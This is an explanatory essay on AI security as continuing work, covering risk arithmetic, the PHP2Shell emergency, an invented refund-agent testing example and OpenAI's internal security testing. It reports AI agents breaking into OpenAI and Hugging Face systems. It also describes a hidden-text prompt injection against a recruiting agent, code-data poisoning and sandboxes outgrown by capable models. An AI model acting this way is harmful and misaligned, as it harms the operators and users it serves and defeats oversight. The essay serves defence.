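# Security as a Continuing Process in AI Development: Teams, Habits and Culture

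## What AI security protects and why the work does not end

AI security is the practice of protecting AI systems, and the people and data that depend on them, against theft, tampering and misuse. It grew out of computer security and shares most of its methods, since AI systems run on servers, use databases and reach users over the internet like other software. They also contain a trained model, which is worth stealing and which attackers can manipulate through its training data or the text it receives. Organisations treat security as continuing work, with its own staff and schedule, because a system that passed every check in March may be unsafe in June even if nobody made an obvious mistake.

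AI security work varies by organization. A frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, has to protect files that were very expensive to produce from well-funded thieves. An insurer that puts a chatbot on its website has usually rented another company's model and worries mainly about its customers' records. Both have to settle who decides that the system is safe enough, on what evidence, and how long that decision remains valid.

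### Assets and attacks

An asset is anything worth protecting. A frontier lab's most prized assets are its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Weights are files, so anyone who copies them has the model, and nobody can recall the copy. The thief can use the model without paying to train it, run it where the owner can't monitor it, and retrain it to remove the owner's restrictions.

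Training data, user data and source code are also assets, as are credentials, the passwords and digital keys that people and programs use to prove who they are. The insurer holds no weights, but it has a customer database and a credential that lets the chatbot read that database. The credential deserves as much care as the records because someone who stole it could read them.

An attacker may not need to know anything about AI to steal a model's weights. They could email an engineer a link to a convincing copy of the company's login page and capture the password and one-time code the engineer types in. Within an hour, they could be logged in as the engineer and downloading the weights.

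Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Suppose an attacker knows that a lab collects public code from the internet. The attacker publishes several hundred small projects in which a common login routine contains the same subtle weakness. A model trained on these projects may learn to write the weakness into its users' programs, and the users won't know where it came from.

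In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a model's input that makes the model follow the outsider's instructions. For example, if a recruiter uses an AI model to sort job applications, an applicant can hide an instruction to rank them first by writing it in white letters on a white page. The damage grows when the model is an agent, which means it takes actions with tools over many steps. If the recruiter's agent can also send email, the applicant can use the hidden text to instruct it to forward the other applications to a stranger.

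Attackers can get into an AI company indirectly, through its software suppliers. AI developers build on hundreds of free software packages, many of them maintained by one or two volunteers. An attacker who takes over a volunteer's account can publish an update that copies the credentials from every machine that installs it, so a company can lose its credentials even if its own code is flawless.

The last route is through an insider, such as an employee or contractor, who may misuse their legitimate access or have it misused by someone else. A contractor who reads user conversations to rate the model's answers could sell some of those conversations. Controls at the company's perimeter do little to stop insiders, because they already have access.

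### The vocabulary of defence

The recruiter's agent is prone to following instructions in an application. This is a vulnerability, a weakness that a person or an AI agent could use to cause harm. Removing the agent's ability to send email is a control, a measure that lowers a security risk. Access limits, tests and reviews are also controls. Even without email, a hidden line in an application can distort the ranking. The risk that remains after controls are in place is called residual risk, and a named person should accept or refuse it. If no one is assigned that decision, the company accepts the risk by default and may not realize it.

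A red team is a group of people or models assigned to attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Its findings inform the improvement cycle, a repeated sequence of listing assets, assessing threats, adding controls, testing, monitoring, responding and revising. Several published standards prescribe some form of this cycle.

Security measures don't work if people bypass them, so security specialists also talk about security culture, the shared beliefs and habits that determine how people treat security when nobody is checking. They usually divide it into the three levels of culture that Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, described in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985). The surface level is visible practices, which a visitor to the office could observe. The next is stated values, the reasons people give for what they do. The deepest is unstated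 assumptions, which people have held for so long that they no longer notice them.

At an AI company, the visible practice might be a form that every team fills in before a launch. The stated value, shown on a slide at every company meeting, is that safety comes before speed. The unstated assumption might be that whoever holds up a launch will not lead the next project. Where the levels conflict, Schein expected the assumptions to explain what people do, so engineers at this company would fill in the form in a way that raises no questions. He also warned that visible practices are easy to see but hard to interpret. Full attendance at security training could mean that staff care about security, or only that they want the reminder emails to stop. A manager can introduce a form in a week, but the assumption changes only after staff have seen what happens to a colleague who holds up a launch.

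### Why there is no finished state

The case for treating security as permanent work has four steps, and they do not all carry the same weight.

An AI system changes whenever developers swap in a newer model, reword its standing instructions, connect another tool or add a source of data. Their earlier checks applied to the version they had at the time. For example, the recruiter's agent was fairly harmless before someone gave it access to email, so checks from that time would not cover the risks that email added.

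An AI system's surroundings change even if its developers leave it alone. Suppliers update their software packages, and customers find uses that nobody planned for, such as asking an insurer's chatbot about their symptoms. A service also becomes a more attractive target as it grows from ten thousand users to ten million.

Attackers improve, and a weakness that nobody knows how to exploit becomes dangerous once somebody works out how, even if the code has not changed.

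Tests never cover every case. A model that accepts 100 words of input from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10,000 to the power of 100 possible inputs, which is a 1 followed by 400 zeros. A tester who had tried a million inputs a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried about a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Testers therefore try a sample of inputs, which they choose by guessing what an attacker might do. For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program has a given property on every input. The proof covers only the property they wrote down, and it holds only if their assumptions about the machine are correct. Nobody has yet defined "behaves safely" for a language model precisely enough to prove it.

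A company could answer the first step, and part of the second, by freezing its system and cutting it off from the internet. Some industrial plants do something close to this. Freezing the system does not help with the other two steps, because the system keeps the flaws that its tests missed, and attackers have longer to study it. The argument depends most on the incompleteness of tests. If a test were complete, security would still mean rerunning it after each change, but a machine could do that without any need for judgement.

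Security work is still worthwhile. Developers can remove whole classes of flaw, and a system can be much safer this year than last, but no check is good enough to justify ending the checks.

### What is different about AI

All four steps apply to a payroll program. Three features of AI systems make them bite harder.

A language model's behaviour is learned rather than specified line by line. When a payroll program pays the wrong person, a developer can find the faulty line, correct it and say with some confidence what the correction does. If a language model obeys instructions hidden in white text on a white page, there is no faulty line to correct, because the behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together. Developers can train the model further or put a filter around it. This makes the bad behaviour rarer but does not show that it is gone, because an attacker can always try another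 wording.

Retraining can undo a fix. For example, one team might train a model to refuse requests for other customers' details. Three months later, another team trains the same model on transcripts of friendly, obliging service staff, and the refusals weaken. The fix was not stored in a separate part of the model, so the second team could weaken it without working on it directly. It is therefore safest to treat a retrained model as a new system. Software developers rerun old tests after every change to catch relapses, and AI developers can do the same, but they need to test many wordings of a request because a single wording reveals little. The result is a failure rate, and somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable.

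The third feature is that a model's abilities can outgrow the controls around it, which has no real counterpart in older software. A control can become inadequate even when it is as strong as it was when approved. Developers commonly run agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. But a sandbox is software and has flaws, so one that contains today's model may fail to contain a successor that can find them. Human review can also become inadequate, because a person can read every step of an agent that takes twenty actions a day but not of one that takes twenty thousand.

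### Two small calculations

Some arithmetic shows how quickly small risks and small shortfalls add up. Suppose a company changes its AI system 50 times a year, about once a week, and that each change has a 2% chance of adding a serious flaw, independently of the rest. A single change is clean with probability 0.98. All 50 are clean with probability 0.98 to the power of 50, which is about 0.36. The chance of at least one serious flaw in the year is therefore

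1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

The probability passes one half at the 35th change. If better review halved the risk per change to 1%, the yearly figure would still be just under 40%. To get it below 5%, the company would have to cut the risk per change to about 0.1%, a twentyfold reduction.

The 2% figure is invented, and real changes range from a corrected typo to a new model. It is also doubtful that the flaws are independent. If the same tired reviewer approves everything, flaws will tend to cluster, which lowers the chance of having any in a given year but raises the number when they do occur. The calculation also ignores how long a flaw stays open, though one that staff catch in two days is usually less dangerous than one that remains for two years. Most importantly, it counts only flaws introduced by changes, so it would wrongly assign a yearly risk of zero to a company that changed nothing.

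Suppose a company finds 20 flaws a week and fixes 18. The backlog grows by two a week, or 104 a year, which a manager might well tolerate. If AI tools then double the number it finds and it still fixes 18, the backlog grows by 22 a week, or 1,144 a year.

| Found per week | Fixed per week | Growth of the backlog per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 104 |
| 40 | 18 | 1,144 |
| 40 | 36 | 208 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 |

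If the company finds twice as many flaws but fixes the same number, its backlog grows eleven times as fast, because the backlog grows by the small difference between the flaws found and the flaws fixed. Even if the tools also double the number fixed, the backlog grows twice as fast as before. To keep the backlog steady, the company has to fix 2.2 times as many flaws as it used to.

This picture is also incomplete. It gives a cosmetic bug the same weight as a flaw that lets an attacker in, and it is based on an endless supply of flaws, although a burst of discoveries in old code may taper off. A fix protects nobody until users install it. Because finding a flaw does not create it, a system with a long list of known flaws may be safer than one with a short list from a company that was not looking. The backlog is dangerous because attackers can buy similar tools and find the same flaws.

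The table also assumes that every reported flaw is real. Alexandre Daubois works on the small team that handles security reports for PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) wrote that between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 CVEs, the public identifiers for confirmed vulnerabilities, and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, impossible to reproduce or not vulnerabilities. That is about seven dismissals for every CVE, and a backlog remained. Daubois explained that AI tools have made reports much easier to write, while a false report takes as long to rule out as a real one takes to confirm. The team uses AI to check reports and to group those with a common cause, but a person decides every case and writes or reviews every patch. At PHP, at least, the people who can judge reports are short of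 time, and a company that buys a flaw-finding tool without adding such people may mostly get a longer backlog.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

A week after Daubois's post appeared, PHP's maintainers had to release emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities, together known as PHP2Shell. An outsider could use them to take over a web server without a password. PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known, according to figures cited in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026), and the flaws were more than a decade old.

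The maintainers had seen the first signs in 2024. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, described what happened in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A developer fixing one of the problems found by an outside audit noticed a deeper fault. The team could imagine an attack that used it, but nobody found one that worked, and other issues looked more urgent. Every possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes from many outside developers. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on which drawbacks to accept, so work on the repair started and stopped for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed it on how the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

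The attackers' task then became easier. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began to audit PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cybersecurity models. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack with the same root cause as the 2024 fault, a weakness the team had shelved as theoretical. OpenAI independently reported that cause on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported another method of attack two weeks later.

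The Foundation made the fix its top priority, and ten weeks of confidential work followed. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, described the process as in some ways a model of cooperation between researchers and AI companies, until it broke down at the end. Poireault and EconoTimes, in *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026), together give the hours.

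| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | A decoy server that Amazon runs to study attackers records an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The identifiers of the two flaws begin to circulate online |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | The first of several early attack programs reaches Amazon's decoys |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP's security team releases the fixes, a day ahead of plan |
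| Within 45 minutes of the announcement | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, sees tens of thousands of attempts |
| Within two hours | Cloudflare sees hundreds of thousands, and later millions |

Most people who ran PHP servers had no safe time to patch. At least one attacker was trying to exploit the flaws four days before a fix existed, and once the fix was out, attempts multiplied faster than most firms could respond. French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could patch. Operators spent much of the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new package and how to confirm it was installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). An up-to-date list of assets would have answered these questions. Many operators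 also depended on one volunteer, Ondřej Surý, who turned the source code into packages they could install across large numbers of servers.

The huge counts of attempts overstate the harm, because not every attempt leads to a break-in. Amazon's researchers could not tell whether the early attempts would have worked against real systems. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) admitted that he had expected a wave of mass hacks and that none came at first. He explained that the largest web hosts had received the fixes in advance and that, by luck, the flaws were hard to exploit. But by 28 October attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network with links to the US government, as Corvin reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026). In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the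 industry had overreacted.

Even firms that installed PHP's 21 October patch within an hour of its release had to patch again on 19 November, when the maintainers issued fixes for 17 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, noted that the November release also dealt with an incomplete fix from October. Bar (2026), in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities*, warned that the protections firms had put in place in October did not cover all of the new flaws, although nobody had yet reported attacks exploiting those flaws.

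Some groups had more time to act than others. The maintainers knew about the fault for two years and spent much of that time undecided. The largest web hosts received the fixes before the public release, while most other firms that ran PHP had at most a day's warning. AI tools shortened the time between suspecting a flaw and having a working attack, which made the old habit of leaving theoretical problems for later far riskier.

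### Process, product and outcome

The idea that security is never finished is older than modern AI. Its best-known wording comes from the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who wrote in *The Process of Security* (2000) that "security is a process, not a product." He was criticizing buyers who trust the next product, upgrade or patch to solve the problem. He noted that specialists had understood buffer overflows, a type of programming error, since the 1960s, yet these errors still accounted for over two-thirds of the official US security advisories in 1998. He also wrote that most successful attacks on networks used flaws for which a patch already existed, but administrators had failed to install it or users had reinstalled the vulnerable version.

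Schneier thought firms should ask how much risk they were carrying, rather than whether they had avoided a threat. Credit card companies in the United States were losing $10 billion a year to fraud, but they stayed in business without perfect security because they could estimate their losses and keep them tolerable. He was also explicit that processes do not replace products but are the way to use them well. For example, somebody reads the logs, installs the patches and notices the intruder who got past the firewall.

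Adam Shostack, a security engineer, thought this was half right. In *Security is about outcomes, not about process* (2009), he asked whether one would rather tell the board that the company had no incidents last year and isn't sure why, or that thieves raided the customer database nine times despite an internationally recognised security programme that scored in the top quartile. Customers care whether their information is safe, not which management framework the company follows. He thought the profession talks about process because it has so little data on outcomes. Firms will describe their training at length but won't answer when asked whether it worked.

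Shostack's readers reasonably objected that a company that cannot explain its quiet year may also be unable to tell whether the year was quiet, since undetected thefts look the same as no thefts. Another reader imagined a bank with guards and alarms that nobody has ever tried to rob. The guards may have deterred robbers, or there may have been no robbers to deter, and the bank's records cannot show which. It is similarly unclear why PHP avoided disaster in October, which Whittaker credits to both careful coordination and luck. Shostack answered his critics with a milder version of his claim, that firms invest in process to achieve outcomes, "not to wallow in process".

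In *Cybersec-cliché* (2013), on the blog of his firm Errata Security, Robert Graham accepted that products are no magic pill but argued that process isn't one either. It cannot make up for a bad product or for staff who lack the skills. Worse, he thought, under-skilled staff use process to hide their inadequacy, and resources then go into maintaining the process itself. One reader gave the example of government-style certification, where many staff can tell whether a setting matches the approved baseline but have no idea what it does. A reader from a password-manager company used Schneier's phrase to reassure customers alarmed by security updates, and Graham later conceded that the cliché still had its uses.

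The PHP case supports much of each view. No product or single audit made PHP safe, as Schneier would have predicted. The team had a process that produced no fix for two years, which is Shostack's point. Only a few people understood the language's engine well enough to repair it, and no procedure could have replaced them, which is Graham's point. But how the team made decisions also mattered. Its members have since begun to change their rules so that a majority can decide. A majority vote in 2024 might have produced an imperfect fix long before anyone had a working attack.

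Security needs continuing work because no product, patch or test makes a system permanently secure. That work is valuable to the extent that it reduces successful attacks and the harm they cause, which takes skilled people and reasonably sound products. Records of meetings held and forms completed are weak evidence that a firm has achieved this. Data on these outcomes are still scarce, so firms will often have to rely on closely related measures, such as the number of hours between a fix becoming available and its installation on the last exposed server.

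## Setting up and running the improvement cycle

Each improvement cycle has eight steps. Each step needs a person to do it and a record that someone else can check later, because without a record others can't tell whether the step was done.

| Step | Who does it | Record it leaves | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Engineers who run the system | Dated list of assets, each with an owner | A bill, log or incident involves something missing from the list |
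| Threat assessment | Security specialist, engineers and front-line staff | Short account of likely attackers, their routes and their aims | An attack arrives by a route nobody wrote down |
| Ranking of risks | The same group, with whoever would bear the loss | Risk register, a table with one row per risk | Nearly every risk is "medium", or the work ignores the ranking |
| Choice of controls | Engineers | Each control, the risk it reduces and the person who maintains it | Nobody knows what a control is for, or staff routinely bypass it |
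| Testing | Someone who did not build the controls | The attempts, the version of the system and the results | Nobody can rerun the test, or no test ever fails |
| Monitoring | Engineer on duty, with help from finance or support | Logs, alerts and what staff did about them | A customer or a bank notices the problem first |
| Response | A named person who may switch the system off | Timeline of events and decisions | Staff spend the first hour looking for someone with authority |
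| Revision | The system's owner | Dated changes to the earlier records | The same weakness comes back |

The order matters most the first time through the cycle. After that the steps overlap, because monitoring is continuous and engineers go straight back to choosing controls after a bad test result.

### From the inventory to the controls

The example in this section is an online kitchenware retailer with 400 employees. The company and all its figures are invented. Its customer-service agent runs on a rented model, reads incoming email, looks up orders and issues refunds. Two engineers maintain the agent, and one security specialist covers the whole company. Maria Lind, the head of customer operations, pays for refunds out of her budget.

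The engineers begin by listing what the agent can reach: the support mailbox, the customer database, the account with the model's supplier, the agent's standing instructions and a credential for the payment system. They note what each credential permits and discover that someone copied the payment credential from the finance team during a trial, so the agent can refund an order of any size. The retailer also supplies restaurants, and its largest order last year was $40,000.

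The retailer's engineers cannot rely on the supplier's documents for this. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed research on how developers document machine-learning systems and found that they often leave security out. In one study, fewer than half of the models had a model card, the short standard description that developers are supposed to publish with a model. Fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations.

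For the threat assessment, the specialist and the engineers invite someone from the support desk, who knows how customers already cheat. They write down three threats. A stranger could hide instructions in an email and get a refund on an order that was never returned. A stranger could also make the agent reveal another customer's address. Ordinary customers could also falsely claim that a pan arrived dented, as they did long before the agent existed.

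People tend to miss attacks they have never heard of. Appel cites interviews in which almost two-thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common types of attack the interviewers named. A published list helps. In November 2026 the US standards agency, NIST (2026), released a draft catalogue of attacks on machine learning, now focused on agents. It sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. A team can go through it in an afternoon and ask whether each attack could happen to them.

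The group then ranks the threats by how much each could cost the retailer before anyone noticed. Many firms instead score likelihood and harm from one to five and multiply the two, but this gives a weekly nuisance and a once-a-decade disaster the same score of five. The refund threat comes first by a wide margin, because a single email could cost $40,000. The group adds its row to the risk register with Lind's name on it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), draft guidance for NIST, treats such registers as the means of passing technical risks up to senior leaders, who can then weigh them beside the company's other risks.

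Some controls make an attack less likely to succeed, and others, which are often cheaper, limit the damage when it does. The engineers replace the copied credential with one that allows at most $80 per refund and $2,000 a day, and staff handle anything larger. The payment system enforces both limits, so the agent cannot exceed them even if a malicious email persuades it to try.

### Testing the refund agent

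The specialist and a hired tester write 500 emails that try to make the agent issue a refund against company policy, and 15 succeed. The engineers then take the payment credential away from the agent. It now fills in a form with an order number, an amount and a reason, and a small conventional program compares the form with the order records before it pays. The testers write 500 new emails, and two succeed. Both get the agent to record that it has seen a photograph of damaged goods when the customer sent none.

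| | Successful attempts | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new control | 15 of 500 | 3.0% | 1.7% to 4.9% |
| After the new control | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |

The confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Its upper end is the rate p at which two or fewer successes would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ + 500p(1 − p)⁴⁹⁹ + 124,750p²(1 − p)⁴⁹⁸ = 0.025

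The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two successes, and the solution is about 1.4%. The two intervals do not overlap, so the control almost certainly helped. But the true rate could be three times the 0.4% that the testers observed. Even zero successes in 500 attempts would have been compatible with a true rate of up to 0.7%.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each email has an independent 0.4% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 has a 33% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). At 1.4% per email, the chance is 76%.

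The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the 500 emails resemble what real attackers will send and that each is an independent trial. If the testers produced them by rewording 20 basic ideas, they learned much less than they would have from 500 independent attempts. An attacker with a different idea may succeed far more than 1.4% of the time. The testers were right to write new emails for the second round, because the engineers had seen the first 500 and could have built a control that stopped little else.

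### Accepting the remaining risk

The engineers can fix the photograph trick by having the program count attachments. Other tricks will remain, so somebody has to decide whether the agent may keep issuing refunds. Lind, who would bear the loss and also benefits from faster refunds, makes that decision with advice from the specialist.

Lind can use the 0.4% to judge roughly how hard it is to find an email that works. It is little help in estimating the loss that follows, because a thief who finds one will send it again, and the next hundred copies may all succeed. After that, only the payment system's limits protect her. Finance reviews refunds every Monday, so a thief could take $2,000 a day for seven days, or $14,000, before anyone noticed. Having staff approve every refund would cost about $60,000 a year. Lind accepts the risk and signs this record.

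| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An email makes the agent issue a refund against company policy |
| Evidence | 2 of 500 new attempts succeeded; the true rate may be 1.4% or, against a new kind of attack, higher |
| Largest likely loss | $14,000, if finance catches the theft at its Monday review |
| Accepted by | Maria Lind, head of customer operations |
| Accepted on | 1 December 2026 |
| Expires on | 1 March 2027 |
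| Reopens early if | The model changes; the agent gains a tool or permission; anyone raises a refund limit; finance finds three wrongful refunds in a week; another company reports a theft through a similar agent |
| If nobody renews it | The agent drafts refunds and staff approve them |

US federal agencies have a similar custom, in which the official who authorises a computer system can set a date on which the authorisation ends. Lind has a reason to come back to her decision because she loses her automatic refunds if she ignores it. Without an expiry date, a busy manager can ignore the matter and the risk stays in place. PHP's maintainers had no such date in 2024 when they put off repairing a fault that seemed theoretical. With an expiry every three months, they would have had to defend the delay several times before anyone built a working attack.

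The record covers only refunds. Nobody has yet tested whether an email can make the agent reveal a customer's address, and a low failure rate on one threat is not evidence about another. Address disclosure needs its own row and tests. A different person should probably accept that risk, because the harm would fall on customers and a refund limit would not contain it.

### Monitoring, response and revision

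Once the agent is running, the engineers watch the number of refunds per day and the number of forms that the checking program rejects. A rise in rejections may mean that somebody is experimenting with attacks, which gives the retailer a chance to act before one succeeds. A company with one security specialist may want an AI model to sort these alerts. *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 post by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, advises firms to start by giving a model read-only access to old alerts that staff have already resolved. The model recommends what to do with each alert, and a person makes every decision. The firm can then compare the model's recommendations with what staff did before trusting it with live alerts.

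The response step depends mostly on preparation. The retailer rehearses by asking the support desk to switch off refunds. This takes 50 minutes, because the only two people who can switch them off are in the same meeting with their phones off. The engineers then give the desk its own switch, and the next rehearsal takes two minutes.

In the revision step, the company updates its earlier records with what it has learned. It adds the photograph trick to its list of threats, and it adds the two emails that used the trick to a permanent set of tests that the engineers run after every change. OpenAI does something similar, according to its *The defender’s window is closing*, an undated page that was online by early September. It keeps files named SECURITY.md alongside its code to record what earlier rounds found out about each system, so that the next round can concentrate on changes and unresolved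 risks instead of starting over.

### The published frameworks

Companies have plenty of advice on all of this. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) builds on an earlier project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which collected more than 7,741 recommendations from 52 guidance documents and condensed them to 258. The 2026 guide arranges the work into 18 steps, from self-assessment to improvement, and suggests which teams should carry out each one. Four frameworks come up most often in discussions of AI security.

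| Framework | How it divides the work | Status in December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Plan, do, check, act | Published in December 2023 | Voluntary; auditors can certify a firm against it |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Govern, map, measure, manage | Version 1.0 dates from January 2023; version 2.0 is a draft | Voluntary |
| NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI | Govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover | Preliminary draft | Voluntary |
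| UK AI cyber security code and the ETSI standard EN 304 223 | Design, development, deployment, maintenance, end of life | The code dates from January 2025; ETSI, a European standards body, built its standard on it | Voluntary |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages AI. It has a firm set objectives and assess risks, carry out its plan, check the results through internal audits and management reviews, and act on whatever fell short. This cycle comes from quality management in factories, and it applies to the company more than to any single system. Designated managers have to approve the residual risks, and Lind's signature would fit that requirement well. However, the standard covers everything from fairness to staff training, and a certified firm can still have a refund agent with weak security.

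NIST's risk management framework is less of a sequence, and teams move between its four functions as needed. Governing, which means setting policies and responsibilities, is part of the other three. Mapping describes a system and its setting, measuring covers tests and monitoring, and managing covers choosing and carrying out responses. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 under the title Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework, because the US administration wants "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence". The draft changes less than its new name suggests. According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), it keeps the four functions and 72 subcategories, gives more attention to agents and clarifies who does what. Firms that use version 1.0 will not have to change much. NIST is taking comments until 8 February 2027.

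*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework's six functions include detecting, responding to and recovering from attacks. NIST describes three overlapping aims for the profile: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attackers who use AI. Comments on the preliminary draft closed in January 2026, and NIST held working sessions on it in April and May. NIST's status page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the comments as under review, so suppliers that advertise compliance with the profile are following a draft.

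The UK code has 13 principles covering the five stages of a system's life, from design to disposal. Much of it is concrete enough to use as a checklist. For example, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again. The code also covers the end of a system's life, which companies easily forget. When the retailer retires its agent, someone has to cancel the credentials and delete the stored emails. The ETSI document is a European Standard, which is not a law, but any of the four can still bind a company that has promised a customer to follow it.

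The retailer would probably get the most from the UK code, and could add ISO/IEC 42001 if a large customer asked for a certificate. The cybersecurity profile is more useful to a frontier lab, which expects capable attackers and needs to plan for when one gets in. Whether two successful attacks in 500 are acceptable depends on what an attacker gains from a success. No framework sets that limit for either organisation, so each has to do its threat assessment before the test.

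### Dates and triggers

A company can start a new improvement cycle on fixed dates or in response to an event. Fixed dates are easy to plan for, and scheduled reviews catch gradual changes that nobody would report as an event, such as steady growth in users. But a risky change that occurs at a random time goes unreviewed for half the interval on average, which is six months with yearly reviews and about six weeks with quarterly ones.

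Triggers are faster, but they work only if someone notices the event and is willing to declare it. A product manager who wants to launch on Friday has an incentive to call a change minor. Triggers work better when they are tied to events that software already records, such as a request for a new permission, because nobody has to report them.

Most guidance combines the two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices, from an industry body of frontier labs, recommends internal security reviews before a system's first deployment, after significant changes and periodically after that. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar rule for risk assessments. The hard part is the word "significant", and a company should settle its meaning in advance by listing its triggers. These four belong on almost any list:

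- A new model version. A rented model can change when its supplier updates it, so the retailer should fix the version in its settings where the supplier allows this. Where it can't, it can run its permanent tests every night and look for a change in the results.
- A new tool or permission. Reading email and issuing refunds are each fairly safe alone, and the danger comes from the combination. The engineers therefore need to review everything the agent can do with the new permission, as well as the permission itself.
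- A jump in measured capability. A more capable model may find ways around controls that held its predecessor.
- An incident elsewhere. Someone should read reports of attacks on similar systems and write one line on each, stating whether the same thing could happen here and how they know.

AI capabilities can jump suddenly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A lab that reviewed its controls every six months could have missed the entire increase. OpenAI decided to plan as though each new model might reach "High", a level of cyber capability at which its own rules call for stronger safeguards. Under this approach, every new model triggers a review of controls, whatever its test scores.

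A company that changes its system every week cannot go through all eight steps each time. The retailer might run its permanent automated tests after every change, which takes a few minutes, and keep the full cycle for the listed triggers and one fixed date each quarter. If a trigger goes off every few days, staff will start approving changes without checking them properly, so the company should narrow the trigger before that happens.

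### How OpenAI tests its own systems

OpenAI had a direct reason to revise its own cycle after a group of AI agents broke into its research systems in the summer of 2026, and from there into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman said the agents combined previously unknown flaws with login details leaked online, and concluded that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models." The company had resolved eight months earlier to assume high capability in each new model, but that assumption alone had not been enough to keep its controls ahead of the models' capabilities.

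Such an underestimate is a failure of threat assessment, and OpenAI discovered it only through an incident. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. The article did not claim a connection, but it noted that OpenAI had not said who now signs off on such assessments.

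The approach in Brockman's post has four parts. Models check new code for flaws before it ships. Models also sort almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them, though people still make the decisions with the greatest impact. Other models continuously probe the company's systems for flaws, wrong settings and accounts with more access than they need, and test whether the systems have the security properties that staff believe they have. The fourth part is conventional security work, such as separating networks and installing patches. Brockman added that OpenAI did not want to produce more findings for people to check, which would lengthen a backlog like the one PHP's security team has.

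Brockman gave no results for OpenAI's systems. His one worked example was his personal website, where a publicly available model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in roughly an hour. He thought many of them probably could not be exploited on their own. A personal site is also much simpler than a frontier lab's network. His company sells the tools he recommends, although he acknowledged that competitors offer alternatives.

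The figures came in the later account. OpenAI had called an internal emergency and assigned more than 250 people to look for flaws across more than 100 service areas. The work went round a loop of five steps: listing systems, finding possible flaws, reproducing them, assigning each to an owner, and fixing and verifying. OpenAI reported these results:

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
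| Urgent or high-priority issues closed on the first day | 53 | How many were open |
| Findings that duplicated others | 37% | How many findings there were |
| Findings that agents reproduced on a running system | 19.5% | How many of the rest were real |
| False positives after that check | 0.81% | How many real flaws the search missed |
| Assignments that the receiving team accepted | 90.6% | How quickly the team then acted |
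| Fixes that engineers later withdrew | 0.53% | How many of the remaining fixes closed the hole |

These numbers are good evidence that agents can sort many reports, send most of them to the right team and write patches that seldom have to be reverted. The low false-positive rate matters most where few people can judge reports, as at PHP. To achieve it, OpenAI had to build isolated copies of its services in which agents could safely try out each attack, and it began with only the services it could run repeatedly. Sometimes a real flaw failed to reproduce because the test environment didn't work.

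None of the figures shows whether OpenAI is now harder to break into. The company's follow-up checks found that not all the patches engineers had merged into the code were running on its servers, so a count of closed issues may include some that an attacker could still use. After a small trial, OpenAI extended these checks, but it did not yet let the system reopen a case automatically when a fix was missing, because it had not worked out how to allow for normal delays. Its description of the workflow for other companies still lists retesting a fix after deployment as a "proposed" addition.

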